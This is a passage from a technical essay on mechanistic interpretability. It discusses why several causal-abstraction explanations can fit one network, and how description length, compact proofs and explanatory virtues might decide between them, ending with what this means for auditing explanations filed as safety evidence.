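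The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, since they passed every interchange intervention on their variables. But IIA compares only outputs and doesn't disturb unmapped neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria from causal abstraction could help, including a causal justification for every omitted component, but they didn't repeat the count using them. A single task with four possible inputs is also an especially permissive setting. When they trained networks to compute more logic gates at once, from one up to four, the number of explanations fell.

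*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports results for Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that suggest the problem persists at that scale. It compares this to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different elements perform the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers can't assume that two circuits for the same behaviour describe the same mechanism.

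The number of alternatives also seems to depend on how confident the model is. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The paper also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with values from other inputs, so some apparent multiplicity may come from the choice of intervention.

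### Harmless multiplicity and real rivals

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition probably includes some harmless cases. For example, one of the four formulas that fitted their second network is "not (both or neither)". By De Morgan's laws, this is "at least one, but not both" with the interior values negated, so the two formulas differ only in how those values are labelled. Similarly, if a network copies a value from one layer to the next, both locations are correct.

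Descriptions at different levels are also compatible if one refines the other. On the pairs task, distributed alignment search found both the three-gate circuit and a simpler model whose only interior variable is the first pair's relation. Dropping $B_2$ from the circuit gives the simpler model. A program can check that the circuit refines the simpler model by testing whether the simpler model is an abstraction of the circuit. Both are small enough for the program to try every intervention. It should also check that translating the network's state into the circuit and then into the simpler model gives the same result as translating it directly into the simpler model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines a stricter relation, in which each rule of the coarser model corresponds to its own arrangement of rules in the finer one. It also says there is no consensus on which notion of abstraction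 suits which situation.

The three-gate circuit $M$ and the circuit $M^*$, which leaves $D_1$ idle, are rival explanations, even though a recoding makes $M$ an exact abstraction of $M^*$. Two exact abstractions of one system predict the same output for any intervention that both cover, because both predictions are correct. They differ on which variables the system uses, and more swaps of the same kind can't resolve that. If the candidates are only approximately right, or if the search has tested only some interventions, they may predict different outputs for some interventions, and it makes sense to look for such cases first.

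### Counting bits

A natural tie-breaker is simplicity. The minimum description length principle, a standard idea in statistics, makes this precise by choosing the candidate that allows the shortest full description of the data. For an abstraction, the total is

$$\mathrm{bits}(H)+\mathrm{bits}(\text{map})+\mathrm{bits}(\text{exceptions})$$

The exceptions are corrections for the wrong predictions. The whole sum matters because a search can shorten any one term by lengthening another.

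Suppose we describe the three-gate circuit with binary inputs in a coding language that has 16 operations. Naming an operation takes 4 bits, and naming each of a gate's two inputs takes 3, so each gate takes 10 bits and the circuit takes 30. The truth table takes 16 bits, one for the answer in each of its 16 rows. If the only data are the network's ordinary answers, the table is preferred because it is shorter.

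The table loses when the task gets bigger. It needs 81 bits with three shapes instead of two values, and 10,000 bits with ten shapes. The circuit still needs only 30 bits if "equals" is one of the 16 operations. Including interventions in the data also changes the result. In the hand-set network from the first section, swapping the units $h_1$ and $h_2$ between every base and source gives 256 runs. The table does not account for these units, so it gets half the answers wrong, and marking each run as right or wrong takes 256 bits.

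| Candidate | Model | Map | Exceptions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table of answers | 16 | 0 | 256 | 272 |
| The network itself, 36 weights at 8 bits each | 288 | 0 | 0 | 288 |
| Three-gate circuit | 30 | 13 | 0 | 43 |

The 13 bits assign each of the eight hidden units to $B_1$, $B_2$ or neither, which allows $3^8$ possibilities. The readouts add no bits because a program can construct them from the network's runs. Counting bits therefore rejects both trivial abstractions without a special rule for either.

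The exception term also helps with a network that misjudges one pair of shapes. If the error affects only the second pair, the plain circuit is wrong on 9 of the 81 inputs, and identifying those 9 takes about 38 bits. Naming the misjudged pair takes 3 bits, plus a few to say where the exception applies. The shortest description is therefore the plain circuit with one explicit exception, which keeps the readable algorithm separate from the network's error.

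#### Charging for a gerrymandered map

The serial-number map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues must assign a state to each of 4,080 codes that ordinary runs don't produce. Even at one bit per code, storing that table takes 4,080 bits, compared with 13 for the simple grouping. A search that penalizes the number of bits needed to store its map would never choose the serial-number map for this task.

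But the map's description is long only if the map is written as a table. In a general programming language, a short program could generate the same map by following the steps of the proof. The program could reuse the high-level model and the network, which are already available, so its length would hardly grow with the task. A legitimate rotation could easily take longer to describe, since two directions in a layer of 512 neurons take 16,384 bits at 16 bits per number. The coding language for maps therefore shouldn't allow calls to the high-level model or to the rest of the network.

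The penalty can also fail to rule out small distortions. Turning $M^*$ into $M$ requires one extra gate in the map, so describing the system as $M$ takes 30 + 10 = 40 bits. Describing it as $M^*$ takes one gate for $D_1$ and three for $D_2$, which is also 40 bits before counting the rule that copies $D_2$ to the output. The misleading description, $M$, is therefore at least as short as the correct one, $M^*$. The penalty can also fail to rule out parasite features, because a map that creates one can have the same number of parameters as a map that finds a genuine variable.

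### Why the shortest description may be wrong

The coding language affected one result above. The 30-bit circuit lost to the 16-bit truth table on ordinary answers, but in a language whose only gate is XNOR, and which refers only to variables already defined, the circuit takes about 14 bits and wins. A theorem guarantees that the lengths of the shortest descriptions in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. But that constant is the length of a translator between the languages, which can easily exceed the few dozen bits that separate two small circuits. Fixing the language before the search prevents a researcher from choosing one that favours a particular candidate, but it doesn't make the choice correct.

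There is also no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Both can be measured in bits, but the result then depends on how many interventions the researcher runs. Suppose a rotation takes 16,384 bits to describe and errs on 5% of interventions, while a non-linear map takes ten times as many bits and never errs. Correcting a 5% error rate takes about 0.29 bits per intervention. The rotation therefore needs fewer bits in total below roughly 515,000 interventions, and the non-linear map needs fewer above that, even though the network is the same. The number of interventions is somewhat arbitrary, because a researcher can run as many as the budget allows.

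*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the trade-off by fixing the map in advance as a projection onto the activations it keeps. This works when the variables align with those activations. Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity needed for perfect IIA fell during training, which is some evidence that the complexity of a learned map reflects something real.

A deeper problem is that networks need not be simple. Geiger and colleagues argue that simplicity is a reasonable guide because learning systems seem to favour short descriptions, and because memorised solutions sometimes give way to general algorithms during training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) tests part of this by comparing trained networks with an ideal compressor. As data grows, the compressor switches from solutions based on one kind of feature to solutions based on another. The paper reports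 that making features more complex or more predictive changes which features networks use, as the theory predicts. However, its candidate solutions use separate sets of features, whereas a real network could combine several sets.

Even if training favours simple solutions, their simplicity has to be measured across everything the network has learned, not on one task. In the earlier months example, rotating around a circle of twelve is arguably simpler for months alone than ordinary addition followed by a conversion, but Llama needs ordinary addition for other tasks and reuses it. A search that minimised description length on months alone might have chosen the wrong algorithm.

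Simplicity may also leave ties or near-ties. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to one explanation, and they ask whether a completely different candidate should lose because it has one more node. Proving that a candidate is the simplest also takes a lot of computation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one example is enough to show that some circuit of a given size suffices, but showing that no smaller circuit does requires testing all the smaller ones. A search therefore usually supports only the claim that its result is the simplest it found.

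### Proof length and explanatory virtues

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a different measure of simplicity. They use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, then measure the proof's length and the bound's tightness. A brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which is exact but slow. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that many inputs behave alike. The first section's check of the hand-set network is a small example, since it used four combinations of $a$ and $b$ instead of all 16 inputs.

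Ranking abstractions by proof length gives no advantage to the two trivial ones, the table of answers and the network itself, because neither makes the proof shorter than brute force. A false explanation doesn't help either, because the proof has to hold for the actual weights. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list, using 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

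The main obstacle is noise. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that an explanation leaves out, and a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up. Because of these compounding errors, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key challenge, it is unclear whether the method can work for a large language model. Two different explanations could also lead to equally short proofs, and then proof length couldn't be used to choose between them.

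Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue against relying on a single measure. They compile a list of explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science, which they call Bayesian, Kuhnian, Deutschian and nomological. They find that compact proofs take account of many of these virtues, and they suggest future research on defining explanatory simplicity clearly.

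The Deutschian tradition is named after the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. This criterion seems especially useful against gerrymandered maps such as the serial-number map, which is very easy to vary. The earlier checks with false rules and nonsense algorithms measure much the same weakness. However, a list of virtues doesn't include their weights, so a simpler candidate can still tie with one that covers more inputs.

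An automated search should probably use simplicity only to choose among candidates that have already passed the causal tests. In their benchmark of scores, Méloux and colleagues found compression useful as a diagnostic but not as a criterion of validity, and they left parsimony to future work. If several candidates have similar description lengths under two or three reasonable coding languages, the researcher should report all of them rather than discard one over a 5-bit difference that reverses in another language.

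### Whether there has to be one answer

Méloux and colleagues ask whether the lack of a unique explanation is a problem. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists choose whichever suits the problem. On a pragmatic view, two abstractions of a network are equally good if both let someone predict and control it.

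For prediction, this view is convincing as long as the candidates agree, because it then doesn't matter which is right. A researcher could keep every surviving candidate and compare their predictions for a new input. Any disagreement would be a useful warning, which the researcher would lose by choosing a single candidate too early.

Using an abstraction to control a network takes more care, because two candidates can agree about the output and still imply different changes to the network. Suppose someone wants to remove a behaviour and finds a circuit that produces it. If another part of the network can produce the behaviour by itself, as in the XOR networks with 85 working circuits, the behaviour may remain after the first circuit is deleted. Showing that deleting a circuit will remove the behaviour therefore requires accounting for all the alternatives, whereas showing that the circuit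 is sufficient requires examining only that circuit.

Uniqueness also matters when an explanation serves as evidence about a network's safety. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers explanations filed in an official record rather than published as research. If several defensible analyses produce circuits that behave differently, a developer could choose the most reassuring one. An auditor would need to see the rejected candidates and the selection rule, preferably one the developer fixed before running the search.
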